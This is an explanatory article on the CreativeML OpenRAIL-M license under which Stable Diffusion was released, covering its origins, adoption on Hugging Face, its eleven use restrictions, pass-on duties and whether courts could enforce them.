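# CreativeML OpenRAIL-M: the Stable Diffusion license and its use restrictions

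## Where the license came from and how widely it spread

The makers of Stable Diffusion, an AI model that generates images from text, released it to the public under the CreativeML OpenRAIL-M license on August 22, 2022. The license lets anyone download, change, share and sell the model free of charge, but it prohibits eleven kinds of use, including harassment and medical advice. Anyone who passes the model on must impose the same prohibitions on the next person. Developers later released tens of thousands of other models under licenses of this family. Open source advocates oppose any limit on what people may use software for, so they object to these licenses.

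According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, Patrick Esser of Runway and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich led the work on Stable Diffusion, which built on their earlier research on image generation. Stability AI, a London startup, trained the model on its own computing cluster. The training images came from LAION, a nonprofit that assembles open datasets, and the research community EleutherAI also helped. The license's copyright line names Rombach, Esser "and contributors" but does not mention Stability AI.

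### Weights, and what a license adds

A model like Stable Diffusion consists mainly of weights, the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who wants to run or modify the model needs them. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes the model as a single file of a few gigabytes, and it ran on consumer graphics cards. A week after the release, the programmer Willison (2022) wrote that Stable Diffusion had one crucial difference from DALL-E, OpenAI's rival image generator: "they released the whole thing".

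A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can read incoming requests, refuse some of them, and close the accounts of people who misuse the service. It can do none of this with a copy on somebody else's computer, and it cannot recall the file. Stability AI shipped a filter with the model to remove unwanted images, but the filter was a separate piece of software on the user's side, and the company noted that users could readily adjust its settings. According to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the original developer of an open-weight model often has no practical way to detect what others do with it, let alone stop them.

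*Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2020) defines a license as a contractual agreement in which the owner of an intellectual property right gives someone else permission to use the protected thing. The owner can limit that permission, and software companies have long done so, for example by restricting a program to internal use or to certain countries. If a user breaks the terms, the owner may be able to sue for breach of contract or for infringement of the underlying right, but must first find the violation and be willing to go to court. A license therefore gives the developer of a released model a possible claim against misusers, but much less control than a hosted service provides.

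### From software licenses to BLOOM

The idea of using licenses this way is older than Stable Diffusion. Researchers from companies including Google, Microsoft and IBM founded the Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) initiative after meeting at an academy of the Association for Computing Machinery. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) dates the proposal to 2018, while the RAIL Initiative lists its first prototype licenses under January 2019. The two dates are compatible, because VentureBeat's *RAIL debuts license agreements for the responsible use of AI* reported at the launch that the founders had spent most of the preceding year in discussions with the patent lawyer Christopher Hines, who wrote the license texts.

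The first two licenses covered source code and finished software. They relied mainly on use restrictions, which are terms that forbid using the licensed material for a stated purpose or with a stated effect. Researchers often call these "behavioral-use clauses"; the term in CreativeML OpenRAIL-M is "use-based restrictions". The founders told VentureBeat that they wanted to prevent uses such as an insurer raising customers' premiums based on a fitness-tracking app. Hines expected "several legal challenges".

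Contractor and his coauthors developed the proposal in a paper they first posted in 2020 and presented in June 2022 at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability. Many companies had published ethical guidelines for AI by then, but nobody could enforce them, and legislation was slow. Developers worried about misuse had held their models back. OpenAI, for example, at first published only a much smaller version of its text generator GPT-2, and it offered the successor, GPT-3, only through its own servers. Contractor and his coauthors presented licensing as a less extreme option for developers who wanted to share their work but limit its use.

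Later accounts by members of the group describe a sharper dilemma. According to McDuff and colleagues, a research team that couldn't afford custom legal agreements often had to choose between releasing with no restrictions and not releasing at all. Muñoz Ferrandis (2023), in *Responsible AI Licenses*, adds that a standard open source license could be read as permission for the public to do whatever it wants. The dilemma is somewhat overstated, because intermediate forms of release existed. Meta, for example, had released its language model OPT for research purposes only. But such terms restrict users by who they are or whether they make money, and don't separate harmful uses from harmless ones by either researchers or businesses.

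BigScience was a year-long open project in which more than 1,000 researchers built BLOOM, a large multilingual language model. The participants wanted outsiders everywhere to be able to study the model, while discouraging harmful applications. Jernite, Talat and colleagues (2022), in *Social Context of LLMs*, recount that the project first considered a non-commercial license. It dropped the idea because the participants found it hard to define a commercial application, and because whether a use was commercial often had less bearing on the risk of harm than other features of the use. They decided to prohibit particular uses instead, and drew the list from the model's documentation, the views of participants, scientific evidence and the draft of the EU's AI Act.

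BigScience (2022) dated the resulting license May 19. Unlike the first RAIL texts, it applied its restrictions to the weights while the source code stayed under Apache 2.0, an ordinary open source license. The drafters also had to settle what counts as a derivative, meaning a model made from the licensed one, since people can train the weights further or train a new model to imitate the original.

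### The naming scheme and the Stable Diffusion release

After BLOOM came out, people kept asking whether they were free to redistribute it. They were, but the word RAIL did not tell them so, and Meta's research-only licenses also contained use restrictions and could pass for RAILs. On August 18, 2022 the group answered with a naming scheme, which it published as RAIL Initiative's *From RAIL to Open RAIL*. A license is a RAIL if it contains use restrictions and requires everyone who redistributes the material to keep at least those restrictions in force. It earns the prefix "Open" if it also offers the material at no charge and lets recipients relicense it and anything they derive from it as they choose, as long as the restrictions carry over. A suffix shows which parts the restrictions cover:

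- D for data
- A for an application or service
- M for the model
- S for source code

A license that covers several parts lists their letters in that order, so a RAIL-MS restricts both the model and its source code. OpenRAIL-M therefore means free access and redistribution, with restrictions on how the weights are used. "CreativeML" only marks this version of the license, and ML stands for machine learning.

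The Stable Diffusion team adopted the name within four days. Until then, its terms had been much tighter. ActuIA reported that Stability AI had announced a first release to about 1,000 researchers on August 10. *Release under CreativeML Open RAIL M License* (Esser, 2022), a change in the history of the project's code repository, preserves the few sentences that governed access in that period. The authors reserved all rights, provided the weights for research only and forbade anyone to pass them on without explicit consent. They also prohibited the distribution of harmful or dehumanizing content made with the model. The same repository contained a promise of a public release under "a more permissive license that also incorporates ethical considerations".

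The team already had a use restriction of sorts before it adopted RAIL. The new license replaced one broad ban on harmful content with a longer, more specific list, and it removed the limits on who could have the weights and on commercial use. In the revised notes that Esser committed with the license, the developers allowed commercial use but advised against putting the weights into products without additional safety mechanisms.

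They adapted the license in a matter of weeks from one that a large group had negotiated for BLOOM, a text model. The notes credit BigScience and the RAIL Initiative, and Stability AI thanked the legal and ethics teams at Hugging Face, which hosted the model files and employed several of the people who wrote the BLOOM license. CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022) repeats the BLOOM license's numbered clauses on permissions, redistribution and liability nearly word for word. Its new preamble mentions artists where BigScience had written about language models, and drops the reference to BigScience's ethical charter. The definitions still reflect the license's origin, giving "chatbot, translator, image generator", in that order, as examples of applications built on the model.

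### How many models use such licenses

The best evidence on adoption comes from Hugging Face's Model Hub, a public site where developers share models and can label each one with a license. McDuff and his coauthors collected these labels through the site's programming interface. They found 209 RAIL repositories in September 2022, about 1% of those with a license. By January 2023 there were 4,035, or 10%, and by January 2024 there were 41,700 out of 174,163 licensed repositories, or 24.0%. Only the Apache license was more common, at 38.1%. During 2023 the number of RAIL repositories grew roughly tenfold, while the total number of licensed repositories grew roughly fourfold.

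Many of the 41,700 repositories do not reflect an independent decision to use this kind of license, because a repository is often a modified copy of an existing model, and anyone who publishes a modified Stable Diffusion has to keep the restrictions. McDuff and colleagues attribute the growth to a few prominent projects and their derivatives, and text-to-image models, which followed Stable Diffusion, were the most common type under RAILs. When the researchers counted downloads instead of repositories, RAILs came fourth, behind the Apache, MIT and Creative Commons licenses. The researchers also counted all RAILs together, so the share of CreativeML OpenRAIL-M is unknown, although it was probably large.

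A follow-up, *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025), examined 1.7 million models on the same site, of which almost 650,000 had a license, and put RAILs at a lower share, 12.1%. The two studies may not have counted the same licenses. In 2024 the researchers counted the license of Meta's language model Llama 2 separately from the RAILs. In 2025 they wrote that they make no distinction between RAILs and other licenses with use restrictions, such as those of Llama, Google's Gemma and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. They do not list the labels behind the 12.1%.

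Even so, the share most likely fell. If the later figure includes licenses such as Llama's, it should be compared with 26.0% for January 2024, which counts RAILs plus the 3,566 Llama 2 repositories. If not, it should be compared with 24.0%, which counts RAILs alone. Either way, the share dropped by about half, provided the researchers read the site's labels similarly both times. The absolute number rose to roughly 78,000, and McDuff and colleagues can speak of increasing adoption in that sense. It is impossible to tell whether RAILs in the narrow sense grew at all after January 2024, since the newer company licenses could account for the whole increase. Some developers also dropped use restrictions. DeepSeek, for example, put them on its V3 model but released the later R1 under the MIT license, which has none.

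Chae and colleagues looked at the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face on January 11, 2026. Custom licenses with use restrictions, a category that combines RAILs with the Llama and DeepSeek licenses, still covered 17.8% of them, while 61.4% had permissive open source licenses. Because the sample includes only popular models, these figures can't be used to extend the earlier series.

### What Stability AI used next

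Stability AI stayed with the RAIL family for a little over a year. Stable Diffusion 2 came with a revised text, CreativeML Open RAIL++-M, which carries the date November 24, 2022 in ScanCode LicenseDB's *BigScience Open RAIL-M2 License* (2022), an entry in a catalog of software licenses. The company used the same license for its larger model SDXL 1.0 in July 2023, as it stated in Announcing SDXL 1.0. (The 2025 study mentions in passing that Stable Diffusion switched to an open source license for a time. The licenses of these releases show no such step.)

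Stability AI then began to limit commercial use. In a license dated December 6, Stability AI (2023) restricted certain new models to non-commercial research. That license also refers to an acceptable use policy on the company's website, which the company may update, whereas the list of use restrictions in CreativeML OpenRAIL-M is part of the license text. The Stability AI Community License followed in 2024. Its July 5 version allows research, non-commercial use and limited commercial use free of charge, and keeps access free for people and organizations with annual revenue below one million US dollars (Stability AI, 2024).

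Neither of these licenses would qualify for the prefix "Open" under the 2022 naming scheme, because both make free use depend on who the user is or whether money is involved. BigScience had considered a criterion of that sort and rejected it as a poor guide to harm. A revenue threshold, however, lets a company charge its larger customers. The change in licensing doesn't affect the original Stable Diffusion weights, because the copyright permission in CreativeML OpenRAIL-M is perpetual and irrevocable. People who hold those weights can keep using and sharing them under the August 2022 terms.

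## What the license permits, forbids and passes on

The license that CompVis published has twelve numbered paragraphs and an appendix, Attachment A, which contains the eleven use restrictions. It calls the weights the "Model" and the source code, scripts and documentation the "Complementary Material". It grants rights in both, but not in the training data. The use restrictions apply only to the weights and their derivatives.

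### The copyright and patent grants

Paragraph 2 gives every recipient a free, worldwide and perpetual copyright license to reproduce, display, sublicense and distribute the model, code and any derivatives. Paragraph 3 adds a patent license that covers only the patent claims a contributor's own work would necessarily infringe. A recipient who sues anyone, alleging that the model or code infringes a patent, loses the patent license on the day of filing.

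The license has no other express termination rule. Paragraph 2 calls the copyright license "irrevocable", but also makes it "Subject to the terms and conditions of this License". This leaves unclear what happens to the rights of somebody who uses the model for harassment, for example. Perhaps the permission never covered that use but continues for everything else, perhaps it ends altogether, or perhaps it remains intact and the user has only broken a promise. The license also names no governing law or court, so a judge would have to decide which country's rules apply before choosing among these readings.

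### The pass-on duty

Paragraph 4 allows recipients to share the model or host it for others, modified or not, if they include the use restrictions "as an enforceable provision" in any agreement that governs the use or distribution of the model or a derivative. They must also tell later users that the restrictions apply, give them a copy of the license, mark the files they changed and keep existing copyright notices. Paragraph 5 adds that they must require all their users to comply with the restrictions.

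Within these limits, people who modify the model may charge money, forbid commercial use, add prohibitions or keep their version private.

*Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, by the technology lawyer Mitchell (2023), examines the same wording in BigScience's version of the license. Mitchell found a duty to make the restrictions enforceable, but no clear duty to enforce them. Requiring users to comply could mean putting a clause in a contract, warning violators or even suing them, and Mitchell saw arguments on both sides. Mitchell thought a stronger license would have obliged developers to enforce their terms and to report suspected violations to the people they got the model from.

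### Outputs, updates and remote restriction

Under paragraph 6, the licensor claims no rights in the images that users generate, "except as set forth herein". Users are accountable for their images and any later uses of them, and no use of an image may contravene the license. The duty to pass on the use restrictions covers only the model and its derivatives, so an artist who sells a picture doesn't have to attach them.

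Paragraph 7 reserves the licensor's right to restrict uses that violate the license, "remotely or otherwise". The licensor may also change the model's outputs by updating it electronically, and users must make reasonable efforts to use the latest version. These rights have little practical value when the model is a file on somebody's private computer. The license also doesn't define "latest version", so it is unclear whether users of the original had to try to switch to Stable Diffusion 2, which came out three months later under a different license.

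The general-purpose license from BigScience (2022), dated August 18, contains paragraph 7 word for word. The November revision, Hugging Face's *CreativeML Open RAIL++-M License* (2022), keeps only the right to restrict uses that violate the license, and drops the provision for updates and the duty to use the latest version. People who hold the original weights under the August terms are still subject to the longer paragraph.

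### What triggers the eleven restrictions

Some restrictions in Attachment A depend on the user's intent, others depend on the result, and a few cover a whole field of activity. The license does not number the restrictions, so the numbers below follow the order in which it lists them.

| No. | Prohibited use | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Violating any applicable law or regulation | Effect: the use breaks the law |
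| 2 | Exploiting or harming minors, or trying to | Purpose |
| 3 | Generating or spreading verifiably false content | Purpose: to harm others |
| 4 | Generating or spreading personal information | Effect: someone could use it to harm an individual |
| 5 | Defaming, disparaging or otherwise harassing others | Purpose |
| 6 | Fully automated decision making | Field, if it harms a person's legal rights or creates or changes a binding obligation |
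| 7 | Discriminating against or harming people because of social behavior or personality | Purpose or effect |
| 8 | Exploiting the vulnerabilities of a group | Purpose: to distort behavior, with actual or likely harm |
| 9 | Discriminating on legally protected grounds | Purpose or effect |
| 10 | Medical advice and interpretation of medical results | Field |
| 11 | Information for use in justice, law enforcement, immigration or asylum | Field |

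What triggers a restriction determines whether someone can violate it by accident. A company that generates recruitment posters showing only young men could violate restriction 9 without meaning to, if the posters discourage other applicants. Someone who spreads a fake picture believing it is real does not violate restriction 3. The field restrictions can prohibit a use even when it is well meant and beneficial.

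The November revision has the same eleven restrictions, but BigScience's list has thirteen. CreativeML OpenRAIL-M lacks a ban on publishing generated content without disclosing that a machine made it, and a ban on impersonating people without their consent (BigScience gives deepfakes as an example). Omitting the impersonation ban is surprising in a license for an image generator. The other omission is easy to understand, since having to label every picture would have burdened the artists whom the preamble mentions.

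### Four test cases

Suppose someone generates a satirical picture of a politician asleep in parliament. If this never happened, the content is verifiably false, but restriction 3 applies only if the purpose is also to harm others. It is unclear from the license whether damage to a politician's reputation counts as harm. Restriction 5 is more of a problem, since satire usually disparages its target. The words "or otherwise harass" suggest that disparagement only matters if it amounts to harassment, which a single picture rarely does. That reading is more sensible, but a literal reader could disagree, and the license has no exception for satire or public figures.

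BigScience's ban on impersonation would have covered a sexual image of a real person made without consent. CreativeML OpenRAIL-M has no such ban, but other restrictions may apply. Restriction 2 clearly applies if the person is a minor, restriction 5 if the maker wants to humiliate the person, and restriction 1 wherever the law prohibits such images. If someone makes an image of an adult for private use, with no wish to harm anyone, in a country where only sharing it is illegal, only restriction 4 could apply. It would do so if a recognizable face in an invented scene is "personal identifiable information", a term the license doesn't define.

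The police sketch is the clearest of the four cases, though probably the least harmful. An officer who uses the model to draw a suspect from a witness's description generates information for law enforcement, which restriction 11 forbids. The restriction's example is predicting that someone will commit a crime, but the words "such as" introduce it, so the ban isn't limited to profiling. A drawing counts as information because the license defines outputs as "informational content". The ban applies even if the witness consents and the officer exercises their own judgment.

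Whether restriction 10 prohibits a hospital from using the model to illustrate a medical leaflet depends largely on what the picture shows. It doesn't prohibit a drawing of a waiting room on the cover, because that gives no advice. A drawing that shows patients how to inject insulin is part of the advice, so the hospital is arguably using the model to provide medical advice, even if a doctor has checked every detail. The hospital could reply that the doctor provides the advice and the model only illustrates it. The license's text supports both views and makes no exception for professional review.

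### From one user to the next

The license's use restrictions also apply to derivatives of the model. A derivative is any modification of the model, any work based on it, or any other model created by transferring patterns from its weights or outputs "in order to cause the other model to perform similarly". This expressly includes models trained for that purpose on synthetic data from the original.

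A licensor who releases a model under CreativeML OpenRAIL-M takes on almost no obligations. The licensor may act against anyone who violates the license but doesn't have to look for violations.

B fine-tunes the model, training it further on additional images, and shares the result under B's own license. The fine-tuned model is a derivative, so B's license must contain at least the eleven restrictions, and B must also meet the other conditions of paragraph 4. B can't license the weights under Apache 2.0 because, as Chae and colleagues explain, Apache's broad grant of rights and complete list of redistribution conditions don't allow use restrictions to be added. B can use Apache for the training scripts.

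CreativeML OpenRAIL-M defines distribution to include hosting, so a provider that offers another developer's model as a web service must pass on the use restrictions even though no model file leaves its server. The provider must put the restrictions into its terms of service, notify users of them and require users to comply. It is less clear whether the provider must also give every user a copy of the original license, because paragraph 4 requires this for "recipients" of the model and website users receive only images.

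C's terms require D, who makes images on C's website, to observe the restrictions. The license's definition of "You" also includes D, because it covers anyone who makes use of the model for whatever purpose. Contract law determines whether the license can bind someone who has never seen it. D is accountable for the images and their later uses, but doesn't have to impose any terms on the people who get them.

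E receives one of the images but has never used the model, so E is not "You" as the license defines it. The license prohibits any use of an output that contravenes its terms, but doesn't specify whom this prohibition binds. If E uses the image to harass someone, D is accountable under the license, even though D had no duty to warn E.

F collects D's images and trains a model to imitate the one that made them. F's model is plainly a derivative, and if the license binds F, then F has the same duties as B. But F has only handled images, like E, and may never have accepted any terms, and the license does not make clear why F should be bound by it. The definition also depends on purpose. If F instead trained a model on millions of pictures from the web that happened to include some of D's, the result would not be a derivative, because F would not be trying to imitate the original model.

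### Whether the restrictions survive in practice

In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how often license terms get lost along such chains. They collected data on 1.6 million models and traced the popular ones, those with more than 20 likes on Hugging Face, into about 136,000 projects on GitHub, where programmers publish code. They counted a link only if the project's code called the model. In 35.5% of 362,424 links, the project's license conflicted with the model's. Most of these conflicts (84.9%) involved a model with an AI-specific license, such as a RAIL, in a project with a permissive license, such as MIT. Only 0.4% of the links from models with AI-specific licenses led to a project that also had an AI-specific license.

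The 35.5% depends heavily on what counts as a conflict. When the researchers applied the rules of the European Commission's licensing tool, they found conflicts in only 3.2% of the links, and with the rules from an earlier study in 1.1%. They attribute the difference to these older rules, which don't cover AI-specific terms. That is a good reason to distrust the low figures. But their own rule is stricter than CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, because it requires every application to include the original license terms of the model it uses. Under CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, the application's code can have any license, and the conditions of paragraph 4 apply only when someone shares or hosts the model. Instead of the weights, many programs contain a line of code that downloads them from Hugging Face to the user's computer. Their developers arguably don't share the model, although paragraph 5 might still oblige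 them to require compliance from their users. An unknown part of the 35.5% may therefore be legal.

*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later study by much the same team, found a similar pattern in 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. When both the model and the application had a recognizable license, AI-specific licenses carried over from model to application in 4.2% of cases. StarCoder, a code-writing model, is under a RAIL, but 314 of the 321 applications that used it and had known licenses had dropped its license label. The sample is narrow because only about 7% of models on Hugging Face declare their training data. The researchers tracked license labels, not the underlying legal status.

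Modified models test the pass-on duty better than applications do, because anyone who uploads one is in B's position. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) found that the license changed in 14.98% of 320,065 links between a model and another made from it. So license labels are kept far more often when a model is modified than when it is built into an application. But the figure covers all licenses and includes harmless changes, such as from MIT to Apache.

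Laufer and colleagues also put the twenty most common licenses in the order that best fits the direction of these changes. CreativeML OpenRAIL-M came fifth, MIT ninth and Apache thirteenth, so changes tend to go from CreativeML OpenRAIL-M to licenses without use restrictions. A change in this direction does not always break the pass-on duty, because the general label "openrail" came sixteenth and a model under it can keep all the restrictions.

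In *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) studied only language models and used software to fill in missing license labels. They classed 36.8% of the resulting license sequences as incompatible. In 19.3% of the incompatible sequences, the problem was a move from an AI-specific license to an ordinary one.

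There are few figures on CreativeML OpenRAIL-M alone. *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 12,180 GitHub projects and the models they use. Of the conflicts it found between projects and models, 0.89% involved a project with no license that used a model under CreativeML OpenRAIL-M. The researchers reported 60 conflicts of various kinds to the developers, who had confirmed 11 and rejected 9 when the study appeared. Two of the confirmed cases were MIT-licensed projects that relied on models under CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, and the developers fixed both. Another three involved the November revision. So at least some developers had overlooked the terms and were willing to correct the mistake when told.

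None of these studies examined what people did with the models. If a project loses its license label, later users may never learn of the restrictions, which could make violations more likely. But a missing label is not evidence of a violation, because the project may be used only for harmless purposes such as generating landscapes. Users who have received every notice can also still violate the restrictions, for example by harassing somebody.

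Evidence of actual misuse is much harder to collect. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) call the tools for tracking adherence to use restrictions "severely lacking". Software can scan code for licensed material but is less able to detect how people use that material. Outsiders may not even be able to tell which model a web service like C's is running. According to *Provenance Signatures for Low Rank Adaptations of Image Diffusion Models* (2026), fine-tuning can remove the traces that a base model leaves in its images. If C hid the model's origin, A might be unable to prove that the license applied to the service.

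## Whether the restrictions can be enforced

A license can be called enforceable because its wording creates a legal duty, because a court would uphold that duty, or because the duty changes what people do. One may hold without the others, since a court might refuse to uphold a clear ban that a cautious company obeys anyway. McDuff and colleagues noted in 2025 that courts had not yet tested responsible-use clauses, so predictions about CreativeML OpenRAIL-M have to draw on cases about ordinary software, websites and a computer game.

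### Who owes a duty, and to whom

Attachment A begins "You agree not to use", which is the language of a binding promise. The passages about later users are weaker. Mitchell, who found no clear duty to enforce the restrictions, also pointed out that paragraph 5 obliges developers to "require" their users to comply. It doesn't mention getting users to "agree", the word lawyers reliably recognize as the sign of a contract.

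Mitchell also asked who could sue. Suppose BigScience releases a model, a company improves it, and somebody uses the improved version to harass a stranger online. The company has an agreement with the harasser and can presumably sue. Mitchell couldn't tell from the license whether BigScience or the stranger could sue too. By default, only the parties to a contract can enforce it, and only the owner of an intellectual property right can sue for infringement.

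Under US law, outsiders generally can't enforce a contract unless the parties intended it to benefit them. In January 2023, a nonprofit called the Software Freedom Conservancy was testing this exception against the television maker Vizio. It argued that, as a buyer of Vizio's televisions, it could enforce the open source license on the software inside them. CreativeML OpenRAIL-M doesn't name the victims of misuse as beneficiaries, so they would have a hard time relying on the exception.

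Vague wording also makes the restrictions harder to enforce. A judge would have to decide what counts as harm or disparagement, and courts often read an unclear standard-form contract against whoever drafted it. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2025) review the claims an AI developer could bring against a user who breaks its terms. They expect courts to scrutinize vague restrictions more closely than highly specific ones. They also cite an earlier skeptic, the lawyer Kate Downing, and her July 2023 essay *AI Licensing Can't Balance "Open" with "Responsible"*.

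### The copyright route

An infringement claim would be more powerful because copyright binds everyone, including people who have never seen the license. The licensor would have to show that it owns a copyright in the weights and that the forbidden use exceeded the permission in paragraph 2.

Henderson and Lemley doubt that most developers could show the first of these. US copyright requires a human author. In March 2023 the US Copyright Office compared prompts for an AI system to instructions for a commissioned artist, because the person describes what to depict and the machine determines how. Henderson and Lemley think training is similar, because developers choose the data and the method, but an automated process sets billions of numbers that no human picks individually. They add that US copyright doesn't cover procedures or methods of operation, and that weights are essentially a procedure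 for turning inputs into outputs.

Copyright already protects numbers that no human wrote, which is an argument for protecting the weights too. A compiler turns the source code that programmers write into the ones and zeros that a computer runs, and copying this object code is infringement even though people can't read it. Someone who downloads Stable Diffusion also copies the whole file, whereas many of the cases about functional software involved copying only a part, such as an interface. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is a translation of something a person wrote, while the weights have no such text behind them.

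Their answer refutes the analogy with object code, but it doesn't settle who is an author. In 1884 the US Supreme Court upheld copyright in a photograph because the photographer had chosen the pose, costume and light, although a camera made the image. Developers also choose the data, algorithms and parameters, and *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) treats it as an open question whether those choices are enough to claim authorship of the weights. The comparison with photography is strained, though, because a developer can't foresee the value of any weight the way a photographer can picture the result in advance.

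The licensor could try to rely on copyright in something other than the weights. Copyright probably protects the code the Stable Diffusion team wrote, but users can run the weights with other software, and the use restrictions don't apply to the code. The training data wouldn't help much either, because the images belonged to other people and LAION, not the team, assembled them. It would also be awkward for Stability AI to argue that the weights contain a protected collection of images, because artists and Getty Images have sued the company over its use of their pictures.

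European law does not clearly protect model weights either. Henderson and Lemley cite research that raises similar doubts about weights under EU copyright law, which protects only an author's own intellectual creation. The EU also has a separate database right, which protects investment and has no US equivalent. But it covers collections of independent items, and a single weight is useless without the others. UK law may be more likely to protect weights. The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, as passed, protects certain computer-generated works without a human author, and treats whoever arranged for their creation as the author. Weights would still have to count as a literary work or another protected kind of work.

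Two recent European judgments addressed whether weights contain copies of other people's works, but neither establishes that a developer owns its weights. A Munich court found that OpenAI's models had memorized song lyrics. But the High Court in London held, in a case brought by Getty Images, that Stability AI's model was not an "infringing copy", as The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* reports. The London case was on appeal in February 2026, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *World Map Copyright Cases* (2026). In 2026, Chae and colleagues found no settled precedent on whether developers own their weights, and considered weights less likely than source code to qualify for copyright.

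### Conditions and covenants

To prove infringement, even a licensor who owned the copyright in the weights would have to show that the user broke a condition of the license, not just a covenant. A condition limits the copyright permission, so someone who breaks it acts without permission and may be infringing. A covenant is only a promise, and breaking it gives the licensor a contract claim.

In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court treated terms in an open source license for model railroad software as conditions. The license allowed people to copy and change the code provided that they credited its authors and documented their changes. Those terms governed copying and modification, which copyright controls.

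*MDY v. Blizzard* (2010) reached the opposite result. Players of the online game World of Warcraft were using a program that played for them, which the game's terms prohibited. The court held that breaking a license term infringes copyright only if the term is connected to one of the rights that copyright gives. Otherwise, it reasoned, a software company could turn any conduct it disliked into infringement. Although running the game copies it into the computer's memory, the court found no such connection and held that the players had broken only a covenant.

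The pass-on duty resembles the terms in *Jacobsen*. Paragraph 4 allows people to share the model on certain conditions, and copyright covers distribution. Most of Attachment A is closer to the ban in *MDY*. Generating a picture copies the weights into memory, but the picture violates the license because of, for example, the user's wish to harass somebody, which has nothing to do with copying. The licensor could point out that paragraph 2 makes the whole permission subject to the license's terms. But if that phrase were enough, any software company could add it and get the result the court in *MDY* wanted to avoid. Someone who uses the model to harass people may therefore not be infringing copyright, even if copyright protects the weights.

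### The contract route

A contract claim doesn't depend on copyright in the weights. But the licensor would have to show that the user agreed to the terms and is a party to the contract, and that federal law doesn't preempt the claim.

US courts generally enforce terms that a user had to click to accept, but are much more skeptical of terms merely posted on a website. Henderson and Lemley found that people had to click to accept terms when they downloaded Stability AI's models from the official pages, but could use Stable Diffusion without seeing any terms on other pages, such as one that Stability AI itself operated on Hugging Face.

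If nobody owns copyright in the weights, people don't need permission to use a copy they have, so using it doesn't show that they accepted the license. The licensor might argue that anyone who uses the weights needs permission and must therefore have accepted the license, but this argument presupposes copyright.

The next obstacle is preemption, the rule that federal copyright law overrides state-law claims, including some contract claims, that duplicate or obstruct it. Preemption can apply even to material that copyright doesn't protect, because otherwise companies could use contracts to restrict what Congress left free for everyone to use.

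US courts disagree about when federal copyright law overrides contract claims. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an appeals court held that contract rights aren't equivalent to copyright because a contract binds only the people who made it. Under that reasoning, contract claims nearly always survive. In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), another appeals court rejected a lyrics website's claim that Google had breached its terms by copying its transcriptions. The website didn't own the lyrics, and the court found that it was trying to control copying, which copyright law governs. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a California judge rejected a social media company's claims over the copying and sale of public posts because they would have created a "private copyright system" in conflict with the federal one. CreativeML OpenRAIL-M doesn't specify a court, so the result could depend on where the licensor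 sues.

Henderson and Lemley expect bans on building competing models to be the hardest to enforce, because they restrict copying and the making of new products, much as copyright does, and also suppress competition. Restrictions on harmful uses are more likely to be enforceable. A ban on impersonating people protects their privacy, for example, and a ban on unauthorized professional advice protects public safety, so a court could find that the claim is about more than copying.

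Henderson and Lemley imagine that a group uses ChatGPT for a disinformation campaign and OpenAI sues for breach of contract. The group did copy and display text that OpenAI doesn't own, which favors preemption. But OpenAI could reply that it objects to the deception and the damage to its business. The judge in *X Corp.* accepted that state privacy laws should survive preemption, and Henderson and Lemley think responsible-use terms should survive for similar policy reasons. They are less sure that the terms will survive. If other courts adopt the judge's approach, even responsible-use terms could face strong challenges.

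The parts of the license that are easier to enforce under copyright law are therefore harder to enforce under contract law. The duty to pass the use restrictions on to later recipients is a good candidate for a copyright condition because it governs distribution and derivatives. But if the weights have no copyright and the licensor can sue only in contract, that same feature exposes the duty to preemption. The ban on harassment is a poor copyright condition but a comparatively strong contract term.

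Courts are already applying preemption to disputes about AI. Barry Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (2025) describes a New York decision that copyright law preempted the publisher Ziff Davis's unjust enrichment claim against OpenAI for training on its works. The claim did not rest on an agreement, so the decision is only weak evidence about whether copyright law preempts license terms.

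A contract also binds only its parties. The pass-on duty is meant to address this by creating a new agreement each time the model is shared. But Henderson and Lemley observe that people regularly re-upload models with altered or missing terms. Someone who downloads such a copy may have agreed to nothing, and without copyright in the weights, the licensor has no other claim against that person. Courts have sometimes enforced software terms against later users, but generally where the terms were shown again to each new user. The licensor might still have a claim against whoever removed the terms, if that person had accepted them.

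Even a successful lawsuit might recover little money. The Stable Diffusion team gave its model away, so it would struggle to prove that misuse caused it a financial loss. Mitchell notes that a violator may have little to offer besides a promise to stop, while lawyers expect to be paid.

US computer crime law doesn't help enforce the restrictions either. Henderson and Lemley consider a user who removes the image filter from a released model and generates sexual images of real people without their consent. In 2021 the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act doesn't cover people who misuse something they are allowed to access. The user already has the whole model, so removing the filter isn't unauthorized access.

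### The record so far

As of 2025, Henderson and Lemley knew of no model developer that had gone to court over responsible-use terms, even with clear evidence of misuse. They thought the sexual images people were making with models like Stable Diffusion offered perfect test cases. They doubted that cost alone explained the lack of lawsuits, because many developers are large companies and some lawyers would probably take such cases for free. AI companies also have a strategic reason not to sue. They train their models on data from websites whose terms often prohibit it, and if they won a case about their own terms, the websites could use the precedent against them.

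In March 2023, Meta tried to enforce its rights outside court by sending takedown notices against unofficial copies of its Llama model on GitHub, but it gave up as the copies multiplied and people began to contest the notices. Meta was trying to control who had the weights, and it is even harder to control what people do with them.

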